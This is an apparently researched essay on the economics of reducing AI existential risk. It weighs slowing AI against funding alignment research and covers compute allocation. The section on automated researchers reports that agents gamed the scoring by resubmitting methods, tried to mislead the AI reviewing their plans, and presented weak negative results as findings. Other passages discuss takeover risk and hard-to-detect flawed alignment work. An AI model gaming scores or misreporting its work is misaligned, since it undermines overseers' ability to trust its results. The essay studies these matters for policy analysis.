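Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, responded to the paper in his July 2025 conference slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*. He marked the effectiveness of spending as uncertain. He pointed out that Covid-19 killed identifiable people and had measurable costs, while the danger from AI and the remedy are harder to define. He suggested climate change as another comparison, and put US spending on preventing it at about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. He also doubted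 the surveys behind the risk estimates, because question wording and the ease with which people imagine a disaster can bias the answers.

Lashkari also asked whether safety investment is separate from the pace of AI development. The spending in Jones's model lowers the risk without affecting future income. But most of the measures in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the 2024 paper that recommended spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, would affect development too. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, writing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. If he is right, the spending in Jones's model is mostly the cost of a slowdown.

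Jones's August slides keep the same model and don't address these points one by one. They list "slow down and invest in safety research", with a question mark, as one possible way to reduce the risk. They end with a smaller sum, $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP, which Jones calls straightforward to justify. At $10 million a life, spending that much would have to lower the risk by only 0.003 percentage points to be worth it.

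Another discussant, Judith Chevalier (2025), looked at what the US actually pays to avoid a possible extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, she estimates that about $3 billion of spending on asteroid defence lowered the chance of a collision that kills the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, which is less than a tenth of the value usually placed on a life.

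One explanation she offers is that people really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Another is that the public can't judge tiny probabilities and so puts little pressure on politicians. The second fits her evidence better, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Her estimate is evidence of what governments will pay for protection, which can differ a good deal from what it is worth to their citizens.

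### The case without future generations

Jones counts only people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley make a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending than today's, without relying on the value of future generations. They argue that a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its voters for tiny reductions in risk, and the voters would remove it. Under their proposal, governments would also fund measures that mainly help future generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, but only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

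Their example is a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because some people might survive such a catastrophe, each American's risk of dying falls by 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the official range they use, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost of the package.

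Shulman and Thornley use cautious inputs to estimate the benefits. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, and with less severe discounting and a life valued at $11.8 million, the benefits exceed the costs more than twentyfold. The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk, which they defend by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The package is also poor evidence about alignment research, since AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics.

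They are less favourable to slowing technology down. They count paying researchers to stay away from even slightly dangerous technologies among the extreme policies that voters would reject, and they warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases. A slowdown of frontier AI can still pass their test if it reduces risk enough.

### What each option would have to achieve

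For 340 million Americans at $10 million each, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth:

340 million × $10 million × 0.01 = $34 trillion

A delay that costs $5 trillion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.15 percentage points ($5 trillion ÷ $34 trillion per point). A research programme that costs $10 billion a year breaks even if each year of it lowers the risk by 0.0003 percentage points, or about one chance in 340,000. To break even, the delay has to save 500,000 American lives on average, and the programme 1,000 a year.

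The $5 trillion is only one possible cost. The same division gives a break-even point for each of the two-year delays estimated earlier from growth forecasts:

| Forecast of AI's benefits | Cost of a two-year delay | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | $0.31 trillion | 0.009 points |
| Arnon | $1.1 trillion | 0.03 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | $4.3 trillion | 0.13 points |
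| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | $17 trillion | 0.5 points |
| Amodei, high end | $99 trillion | 2.9 points |

The deaths that better AI would have prevented add to the cost of a delay. If AI would again have prevented one death in ten, or about 300,000 American deaths a year, each year of delay costs another $3 trillion. A two-year delay with $5 trillion of lost output then costs $11 trillion, and has to lower the risk by 0.32 percentage points to be worth it.

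These thresholds are low for anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. A delay that removed a thirtieth of a 10% risk would be worth its cost, even with the medical losses included. Using Chevalier's value of $0.75 million a life would raise the thresholds to about 2 percentage points for the $5 trillion delay and 0.004 points for a year of the programme. Many people would then find it hard to judge whether the delay was worth its cost, but the programme would still need to reduce the risk only slightly.

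Income limits also matter more for the delay. The programme costs each American about $29 a year, and the value of a statistical life works well for sums that small. The $5 trillion delay costs each American nearly $15,000, which is heavy but affordable if spread over several years. At $99 trillion, the loss is about $290,000 each, and the simple calculation is no longer reliable.

Both options can pass the test easily, so passing it doesn't show which is better. The ratio of benefit to cost is $34 trillion divided by the cost per point, so the option with the lower cost per point always has the higher ratio. Suppose the $5 trillion delay removes 2 points, at $2.5 trillion a point. A $10 billion programme would pass the test whether it removed 0.01 points or 0.002, but it would be better than the delay only in the first case, where it would cost $1 trillion a point instead of $5 trillion.

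Changing the value of a life usually changes both ratios equally, so their order stays the same, but the order can change if a delay causes deaths. With two years of medical losses included, the delay in this example costs $5.5 trillion per percentage point of risk reduction at $10 million a life, slightly more than the weaker programme. At $5 million a life, the delay costs $4 trillion per point, less than that programme.

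A government that could do both would gain far more than from the stronger programme alone, because the programme is worth $0.34 trillion and the delay is worth $68 trillion before medical losses. A low cost per point is therefore also no reason to stop at the cheaper option.

Published estimates of what safety spending buys differ too much to rank slowing AI against paying for alignment research. Shulman and Thornley's package implies a cost of at most $4 trillion per percentage point of risk reduction, well below the $34 trillion that a point is worth. Jones's baseline implies about $87 trillion per point for the first dollars spent, well above that value. Neither figure is based on evidence about what alignment research has achieved.

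## How far can money replace time in alignment research?

A rough calculation on LessWrong tries to say how much research funding is worth a year of delay. It comes from the same post as the guess that a ten-year delay would cost AI companies $5 trillion. The poster assumes that twice as much time gives twice as much progress, while twice as many trained researchers give only about 1.4 times as much:

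A = √N × ∫₀ᵀ f(t) dt

A is the total progress in alignment before superintelligence, N is the number of trained researchers, T is the time left, and f(t) is how productive the work is at time t, given the AI that exists by then. If productivity stays constant, the formula simplifies to A = T × √N.

A delay that doubles the time might also double the number of researchers, because newcomers could finish their training. If progress is proportional to time and to the square root of the number of researchers, it would then be 2 × √2, or about 2.8, times as great. Matching this with funding alone would take eight times as many researchers, since √8 is also about 2.8. The post put safety spending at up to $0.2 billion a year, so eight times as much would be up to $1.6 billion, which looked modest next to a US military budget of $800 billion.

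The $5 trillion cost of a delay is a total, though, while the $1.6 billion is a yearly budget. Over ten years, the extra funding adds up to $14 billion, so the delay is about 360 times as expensive. The calculation also leaves out the cost of researchers who join during a delay. If nobody new joined, the delay would only double progress, and quadrupling the number of researchers could achieve the same.

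### Other exponents and current budgets

The square root is a guess. More generally, progress is T × N^k, where k is the returns exponent, the power to which research effort is raised to give progress. To match a delay that doubles both time and researchers, funding has to multiply the number of researchers by:

2^((1 + k) ÷ k)

The table applies this to the roughly $3 billion of safety spending that outsiders can identify for 2026, with the cost per researcher held constant.

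| Returns exponent | Researchers needed | Yearly budget | Extra spending over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 times as many | $192 billion | $1,890 billion |
| 0.3 | 20 times | $60 billion | $570 billion |
| 0.5 | 8 times | $24 billion | $210 billion |
| 0.75 | 5 times | $15 billion | $120 billion |

With the post's exponent of 0.5, the $5 trillion delay now costs about 24 times as much as the funding, instead of 360 times. Alignment research gets only part of the $3 billion, so the budgets for alignment alone could be much smaller.

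At 0.2, the extra spending can cost more than the delay. The spending has a present value of about $1.5 trillion at a 5% discount rate, while a ten-year delay costs the US economy $1.3 trillion under Acemoglu's forecast. Under any of the more optimistic growth forecasts, the delay costs more.

Donors alone may give $1.8 billion in 2026, so the field is arguably already getting the budget the post asked for. If the formula were right and the money had turned into trained researchers, alignment research would be moving nearly three times as fast as in 2024. But part of the increase in funding comes from counting more funders, and nobody has measured how fast the research is moving.

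The calculation uses a ten-year delay because it assumes that ten years remain. If only three remain, a three-year delay is enough to double the time. Under the delay formula at 5%, the shorter delay loses about 14% of AI's future value instead of 39%, which would reduce the $5 trillion to $1.8 trillion.

A short deadline also makes funding less effective, because new researchers have less time to work once they are trained. Suppose training takes two years and the exponent is 0.5. With ten years left, matching a delay that doubles the time and eventually the staff takes about ten times as many researchers. With three years left it takes 32 times as many, since the newcomers would work for only one year. So people who expect superintelligence soon should think a delay is better value than the post suggests, at least if the researchers are human.

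The value of a delay also depends on f(t), the value of alignment work done at time t, which the simple version leaves out. Suppose a year of work is worth 1 unit today and rises steadily to 3 units in ten years, for a total of 20 units over the decade. A ten-year pause would add 10 units if it started today, but 30 if it started at the end. The poster expected regulation to slow AI more at the beginning than at the end, so they thought the true gain from a delay would be less than 2.8 times.

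### Evidence on the exponent

One might object that twice as much time wouldn't give twice as much progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. This matters less than it seems. Economists often describe research with an equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion:

(1 ÷ A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research effort, θ is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much more progress extra effort produces at any one moment. With constant effort over a time T, starting from A₀, the solution is:

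A^β = A₀^β + βθ × T × I^λ

Time (T) and effort (I) appear only in the product T × I^λ, which is the forum formula with λ as the exponent. If ideas quickly get harder to find, adding years or researchers produces less progress, but the number of researchers needed to replace a year stays the same.

Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined economists' many estimates of λ in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found an average of around 0.2. The title refers to duplicated work, where extra researchers find what others have found or would have found anyway. If λ is 0.2, funding would have to support 64 times as many researchers to match the delay.

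The average estimate may not apply to alignment research. Estimates tend to be higher when studies measure effort by the number of workers, as the forum formula does, and lower when the sample includes only rich countries, where most alignment researchers work. Sequeira and Neves also found some signs of publication bias.

The underlying estimates are also weak. Erdil and colleagues find that measures of research effort often predict progress no better than a model in which effort makes no difference. Part of the problem is deciding which research to count. They quote an earlier team of economists who gave up on studying the falling price of light because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and no single research budget covered them. Alignment has the same problem, since a model may resist misuse better because of alignment research or simply because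 it is more capable. Alignment also has no measure of progress comparable to the price of light.

Research effort also doesn't necessarily grow as fast as spending. If a funder doubles its spending and salaries rise by a third, it gets only one and a half times the staff. Erdil and colleagues add that the newest researcher may be less productive than the average one. Both effects would make the exponent for dollars lower than the exponent for trained people.

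The poster guessed an exponent of 0.5 because it lies between the values for two kinds of step. If a step needs an invention, and each inventor has an independent and constant chance of finding it each day, twice as many inventors halve the expected wait, which gives an exponent of 1. Some engineering steps take almost as long however many people work on them, which gives an exponent near zero.

The exponent could also change with the size of the field. In another forum discussion, a commenter thought it reasonable that 1,000 researchers would be worth 100 researchers working 2.5 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.4. But with that exponent, 1,000 researchers would also be worth one researcher working 16 times as fast, which seemed implausible to the commenter. Their best guess for realistic increases in the size of the field was 0.55.

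Some alignment researchers doubt that their colleagues' work is cumulative at all. On this view, each talented newcomer starts a separate line of research that still needs years of one person's thought, as general relativity did. More lines can still raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 5% chance of solving the problem in time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40%. But adding lines doesn't help if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

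A power law like N^k also implies that enough researchers can always make up for lost time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He argues that today's tools limit how much effort a field can use at once, and that any more adds nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. That is probably still true in alignment because so few people work on it, but it might not be after a 64-fold increase.

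### What it costs to hurry a project

A project manager can often save time by trying several approaches at once. Suppose that ten approaches might solve a problem, exactly one works, and each takes a year and $1 million to try:

| Approaches tried at once | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 years | $5.5 million |
| 2 | 3 years | $6 million |
| 5 | 1.5 years | $7.5 million |
| 10 | 1 year | $10 million |

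Saving the first 2.5 years costs $0.5 million, while saving the last half-year costs $2.5 million. Even the last half-year is worth paying for if the solution is valuable enough. The example depends on somebody being able to list the ten approaches beforehand, which may not be possible in alignment research.

Real projects follow this curve only some of the time. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) described the trade-off between time and cost for 29 product innovations and studied why it was steeper for some than for others. In software, adding people can save very little time. QSM's *Haste Makes Waste When You Over-Staff to Achieve Schedule Compression* compares teams of 32 people with teams of four on a typical project of 100,000 lines of code. The large teams used about seven times as much labour and finished roughly a week earlier. The data are QSM's own, and managers may have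 given large teams the harder projects.

Software engineers also have a saying, Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project makes it later. A 2019 article in Communications of the ACM disputes the law and points out that it was only ever about projects that were already late. According to the article, there is better evidence that every software project has a shortest possible schedule. Extra staff can shorten a project down to that limit.

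Outside research, hurrying can even save money. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) studied 459 oil and gas projects and estimated that only 12% would have cost more if the company had gone faster, and that finishing a month earlier would have saved $6.3 million on average. But an oil company knows how to build a platform before it starts, and it has capital tied up until the oil flows. The result is much more relevant to the parts of alignment research that resemble construction, such as building test environments, than to finding a method that works.

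### Crash programmes

People who want a large alignment budget often mention the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and took about three years from the US Army's takeover in 1942 to the first bombs in 1945. Apollo cost about $25 billion, or $250 billion to $300 billion today, and took eight years from President Kennedy's announcement to the Moon landing.

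The Manhattan Project saved time by paying for several approaches at once. It built plants to enrich uranium by different methods and reactors to make plutonium. In 1944, its scientists learned that their simplest design for a plutonium bomb would fail. They switched to a harder design that a group at the Los Alamos laboratory was already working on, and tested it a year later.

Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's money. More than 80% went to the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, so most of the budget paid for industry on a huge scale, to put into practice ideas that physicists already had. An alignment programme might also need large-scale infrastructure, in the form of compute, but it doesn't yet have a comparable scientific understanding to build on.

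Apollo is better evidence that an organisation can grow quickly. NASA's yearly spending rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, the same eightfold increase as in the forum calculation. Much of that money went to contractors in an aircraft and missile industry that already employed many engineers. The closest equivalent for alignment is the much larger machine learning workforce, many of whom could probably retrain faster than a new graduate could learn the field.

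Both programmes also had goals that anyone could check, such as making a bomb that explodes. Alignment is harder to check, because an AI that passes every test might still be misaligned. The war on cancer that the US began in 1971 may be a fairer comparison. It greatly increased research spending and contributed to better treatments, but cancer was still a leading cause of death decades later.

We can't estimate the exponent from any of these programmes, because nobody ran a slower and cheaper version alongside. People also remember Manhattan and Apollo because they worked, so they are a poor sample of what governments get for their money.

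### How much new money the field can use

Absorptive capacity is how much new money a research field can use before extra money buys little. For alignment, it depends mostly on how many experienced people there are. Stephen McAleese counted roughly 600 full-time technical safety researchers for 2025. For its study of AI researchers, described below, Anthropic recruited 28 people it called experienced, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average.

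Alignment research grows slowly if every newcomer needs a mentor. If each trained researcher can supervise one newcomer at a time and training takes two years, the field doubles every two years, so it takes six years to grow eightfold and 12 years to grow 64-fold. Organisations with more money can speed this up by hiring senior people from other fields, but these hires also need time to learn which problems matter. Some people who build alignment organisations think that people who can lead research projects are the scarcest, and that a group loses direction when it has more researchers than its leaders can guide.

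Grantmakers are also scarce. The main AI safety funders have about 110 full-time staff for the $1.8 billion they may give in 2026, or around $16 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation has two people for perhaps $250 million. A funder with so few staff can still spend the money by making larger grants to organisations it knows, but that does little to find new ideas. Funders rarely publish how many of the proposals they reject were good enough to fund, which would be the most direct evidence of how much more money the field could use.

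The forum poster who guessed that stopping AI would cost $3 trillion also made the strongest claim about how much money the field can use well, that the results would be "highly underwhelming" if a major country spent $100 billion on AI safety today. The poster doubted that anyone knows which technical problems will be the bottleneck, or what kind of AI the research should prepare for. Tools for understanding today's language models might be useless in ten years if AI works very differently by then. A delay seemed safer to the poster because, about three years before transformative AI arrives, researchers should have a decent idea of what they need and could use extra time well.

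The objection is mainly to governments and poor strategy. The same poster would have been very happy to see smart donors give another $50 billion, and would have liked to spend $10 billion on working out what to do, if money could buy that.

One reply is that early funding makes later funding possible. A government that has never spent more than $10 million on safety is unlikely to jump to $100 billion in an emergency, because officials start from last year's budget. The forum calculation's author adds that money spent now builds expertise that will last until near the end, when the work is most productive. NASA's growth supports the argument for a gradual build-up, since even with an industry to draw on, the agency took five years to grow eightfold. But people who learn methods that become obsolete may have less to offer at the end than this argument assumes.

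*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) gives another reason to spend early, which is that even a failure would teach governments that a serious attempt to solve alignment had not worked. A legislature unsure whether to slow AI down could use that information, provided it came before the AI was built. Fox proposes a fund in which 11 countries each put 1% of their research spending into alignment. He estimated that this would multiply world spending of at most $400 million by almost ten, which implies a little under $4 billion a year. Added to the $3 billion identified for 2026, the same fund would only slightly more than double the total.

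### Buying research labour from AI

AI systems that do research could increase how much time money can replace, because they don't need the years of training that human researchers do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

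Five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix each failure in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score on several public tests. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count, and the agents weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour.

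The best method for each failure also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, for almost every failure, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

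This comparison favors the AI, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not see their ideas' scores and use them to improve, whereas the AI result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better. The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and calls the failures "well-characterized", which describes the result better.

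An AI agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips it used for training, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, a billion dollars buys about 3,300 working years from people or 125,000 from agents. If an hour of each were equally useful, agents would make research labour more than 37 times cheaper. The same budget would then produce progress about six times as fast if the rate of progress scales with labour to the power of 0.5, and about twice as fast if the exponent is 0.2.

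An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), shows how easily agents duplicate each other's work. Nine copies of an older Claude model looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. In seven days, two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance lost by using the weak teacher. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%, for $18,000, or $22 an hour, including training. But when they all started from the same point, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Giving each agent a different hint, even a vague one, helped a lot.

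Letting agents share results also seems to help. In the August study, agents that could read each other's findings closed 23% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 17% for agents that could not. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be chance. If it is real, sharing results is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, tools that let more researchers work usefully at once. He suggests measuring the limit on parallel work by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time. At $4 per agent per hour, running 500 agents for 48 hours would cost $96,000 plus the chips, so a reasonable estimate of the exponent for this sort of task is easily affordable.

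Making researchers faster is a better substitute for time than adding more of them. If the pace of research grows with the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.4, fifty times as many researchers would speed it up less than fivefold, while researchers who work fifty times faster could speed it up by up to fiftyfold. AI agents already work much faster than people at some tasks. Experiments limit this speed-up too, because parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, and only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten that wait.

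### Research that nobody can score

The agents did well on problems where a computer could score each attempt. Independent evidence suggests that agents are much weaker on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. These agents also used Claude Opus 4.8, and for each paper they had six days, $3,000 to run the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

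The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When other AIs pointed out problems in reviews, the agents mostly added caveats. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

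The unspent money is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to buy research this way, since a bigger budget would have made no difference. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions. A second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could do better.

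Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Fixing a known failure that has good tests resembles the work in the Anthropic experiments, and *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also reports an agent that reduces such failures with little human help. Deciding what to test for, or whether a test would catch a model that hides its aims, is much closer to the open questions. David Africa, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, tentatively estimates that AI will take over well-defined theoretical work about 6 to 12 months later than experimental work. If he is right, funders of theory would need human researchers for longer.

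Results can also fail to carry over to real products. When Anthropic tried the best method from its first experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way. Results were better in the August study, where Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version of Opus scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. This gives some hope that each generation of AI can help align the next, although the audit covered only the same ten failures.

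The more serious worry is that AIs doing alignment research will produce convincing work that is wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the AIs are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but alignment researchers might only discover them after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

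Bowkis and colleagues also expect the errors in AI research to be more correlated, because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. If the errors in any two studies had a correlation of 0.1, an invented figure, the average of 1,000 studies would be no more reliable than the average of ten independent ones, and paying for a million more would barely help.

Cheating by AI agents adds to the work of checking their research. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in their study. Agents usually cheated by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but some tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. Another AI did most of the checking, because a person who spent one working day on each attempt would have needed more than six years. If people have to check the most important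 results themselves, the number of experienced researchers still limits progress, and training more of them takes as long as before.

Cheap AI labour can speed up capability research as well as alignment research. If it makes both ten times as fast, ten years of alignment work fits into one year, but the time left before superintelligence also shrinks from ten years to one. The total progress by then is the same. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could fall behind, because capability research gets quicker and clearer feedback. Spending on AI researchers can therefore substitute for extra time only if it increases the share of their work that goes to alignment.

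## If safety research needs frontier compute, who should give it up?

A small alignment programme can rent chips without affecting anyone at the frontier, but one that uses a quarter of a frontier company's compute can't. Companies order most of their chips years ahead, so the supply is more or less fixed for the next year or two. Any large increase in safety compute during that time has to come from chips now used to serve customers or build better models.

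If the compute for safety research comes from capability research, funding safety also slows the frontier. Suppose a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Moving 20 percentage points from capability research to safety gives safety researchers five times as much compute and capability researchers two-fifths less. A comparison that priced the safety funding and the slowdown separately would count the same cost twice.

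Outside funding only partly removes the need for frontier companies to give up compute. A government could rent chips elsewhere, since frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. But much research on the newest models has to happen inside the companies that own them. A big enough buyer would also bid chips away from other users, including the frontier companies.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

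The AI Futures Project suggests four ways for the US government to pace its AI companies. The government could impose a full pause, require companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, or allow only older models to help with AI research. It could also cap risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors who have the same access as employees estimating the risk.

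The project would start with the pause as a stopgap, then use either the minimum shares or the rule about older models, and move to the cap once assessors were ready. It prefers the cap because a company could meet it in whatever way worked. For example, a company might choose a safer design that needs ten times as much compute, or move quickly when it had strong evidence of safety. The cap is also the easiest option to implement badly, because nobody can prove that an assessor's estimate is biased. Companies would push for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

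The project illustrates how a cap might work with an example that starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. The cap lowers that chance to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China, which by the project's estimate would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted.

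The project divides the 40% among three companies and gets roughly 1% a month each, which implies a period of about 17 months. If the cap stretched the period to 30 months, the same 40% would average about 0.6% a month. A rate of 1% a month is very high by the standards of other industries. It is about 14,000 times the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that the US aviation regulator allows.

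The project says it is highly uncertain and chose the numbers as examples. They have since become the inputs to a much more detailed calculation.

### A model of one company

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the example to ask where extra safety compute should come from. This paper and a second one on risk limits are working papers from November 2026, and Gan is the sole author of both. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and says he checked all of it. The numbers in both papers are calculated from assumed risks, based on the AI Futures Project's guesses and several of Gan's own.

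Every chip in the model has one of three uses:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. At full speed these are 50%, 5% and 45%. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the 18 months:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is how productive research is with the models available at that point, and it rises tenfold by the end. Because of the square root, halving the compute for capability research cuts its pace to 71% of what it would otherwise be.

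Safety knowledge, S, grows according to:

dS/dt = σ × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 0.05))

Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, because the company can learn from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety research, so doubling safety compute speeds up learning by only about a fifth. σ is the productivity of safety research.

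The chance of catastrophe per month, or hazard, is:

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

h is state risk, which builds up with time, and k is step risk, which comes with each advance. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. If H is the total hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Nobody has measured σ. Gan sets it so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project gave the 40% figure for a cap on risk, and applying it to a pause is Gan's own choice. This value of σ makes safety research quite powerful, since each month at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later risk. If the same pause lowered the risk only to 50%, safety research would be about 30% less productive.

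The model shows how long a cut to capability research would delay AI. What matters is how much research a company has accumulated, and its research capacity doubles every 12 months (the square root of compute that doubles every six). A company that halves its research share finishes in month T, where:

2^(T ÷ 12) − 1 = √2 × (2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1)

This gives T = 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. By the same formula, moving 20 points from capability research to safety, as in the example at the start, delays the finish by 3.0 months.

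Customers also lose something if the company takes their chips. The value of their services in any month is:

√(quality × i × K)

Quality rises tenfold by the end, and Gan discounts later services by 3% a year. The result is an index, not an amount of money. In the main case, a regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 average months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

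If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, this budget allows their share to fall from 45% to 35.2% and the safety share to rise from 5% to 14.8%. Customers lose 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of its value, because they give up the least useful services first. Safety researchers get almost three times as much compute, so they learn about 36% faster.

### Customers or capability research?

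Starting from those shares, Gan compares two ways to give safety research one more percentage point of compute. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research delays the finish by 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for better models, but safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability. Taking the point from capability research therefore lowers the total hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers.

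How much customers lose from the delay depends on what happens at the finish. In the model, the company no longer needs capability research by then, which frees half of its chips. If customers can use them all, their share jumps to 95%, and each month of delay postpones that jump. In that case, customers lose 68% more when a point comes from capability research than when it comes directly from them. Taking it from capability research gives only 25% more risk reduction, so customers should give up the compute.

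If the freed chips can't serve customers, customers' share of compute stays at 45% and a delay postpones much less. Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research then costs 6% less than taking it from customers, and still does more for safety. The break-even falls between these cases, at a customer share of 63.5% after the finish. If customers would get more than that, they should give up the compute, and otherwise capability research should give up some too.

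It is hard to say which case is more realistic. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to any use, which suggests that it could use the chips to serve customers. But it warns that leased data centres may suit its needs poorly if those needs change.

The bigger problem is the assumption that capability research ends. A company whose AI had just overtaken the top human experts might well keep using half its chips to build something better. Customers' share of the chips would then stay near 45%, and by Gan's rule capability research should also give up some compute for safety research. The danger would also continue after the AI overtook the experts. Gan tests continuing danger separately and finds that it hardly changes the break-even, which rises to 66.2% at most, but he assumes in that test that capability has stopped rising.

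### How much the extra compute achieves

The table shows the lowest risk Gan finds for several ways of using the 11.5% budget. In all of them, the extra compute comes entirely from customers' share, and capability research stays at 50%.

| Use of the budget | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no extra safety compute | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
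| One change of share | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Up to eleven changes of share | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

Using compute for safety research early helps because the knowledge gained protects the company from then on, and three-quarters of the assumed danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, because the company has fewer chips then and its models are worse.

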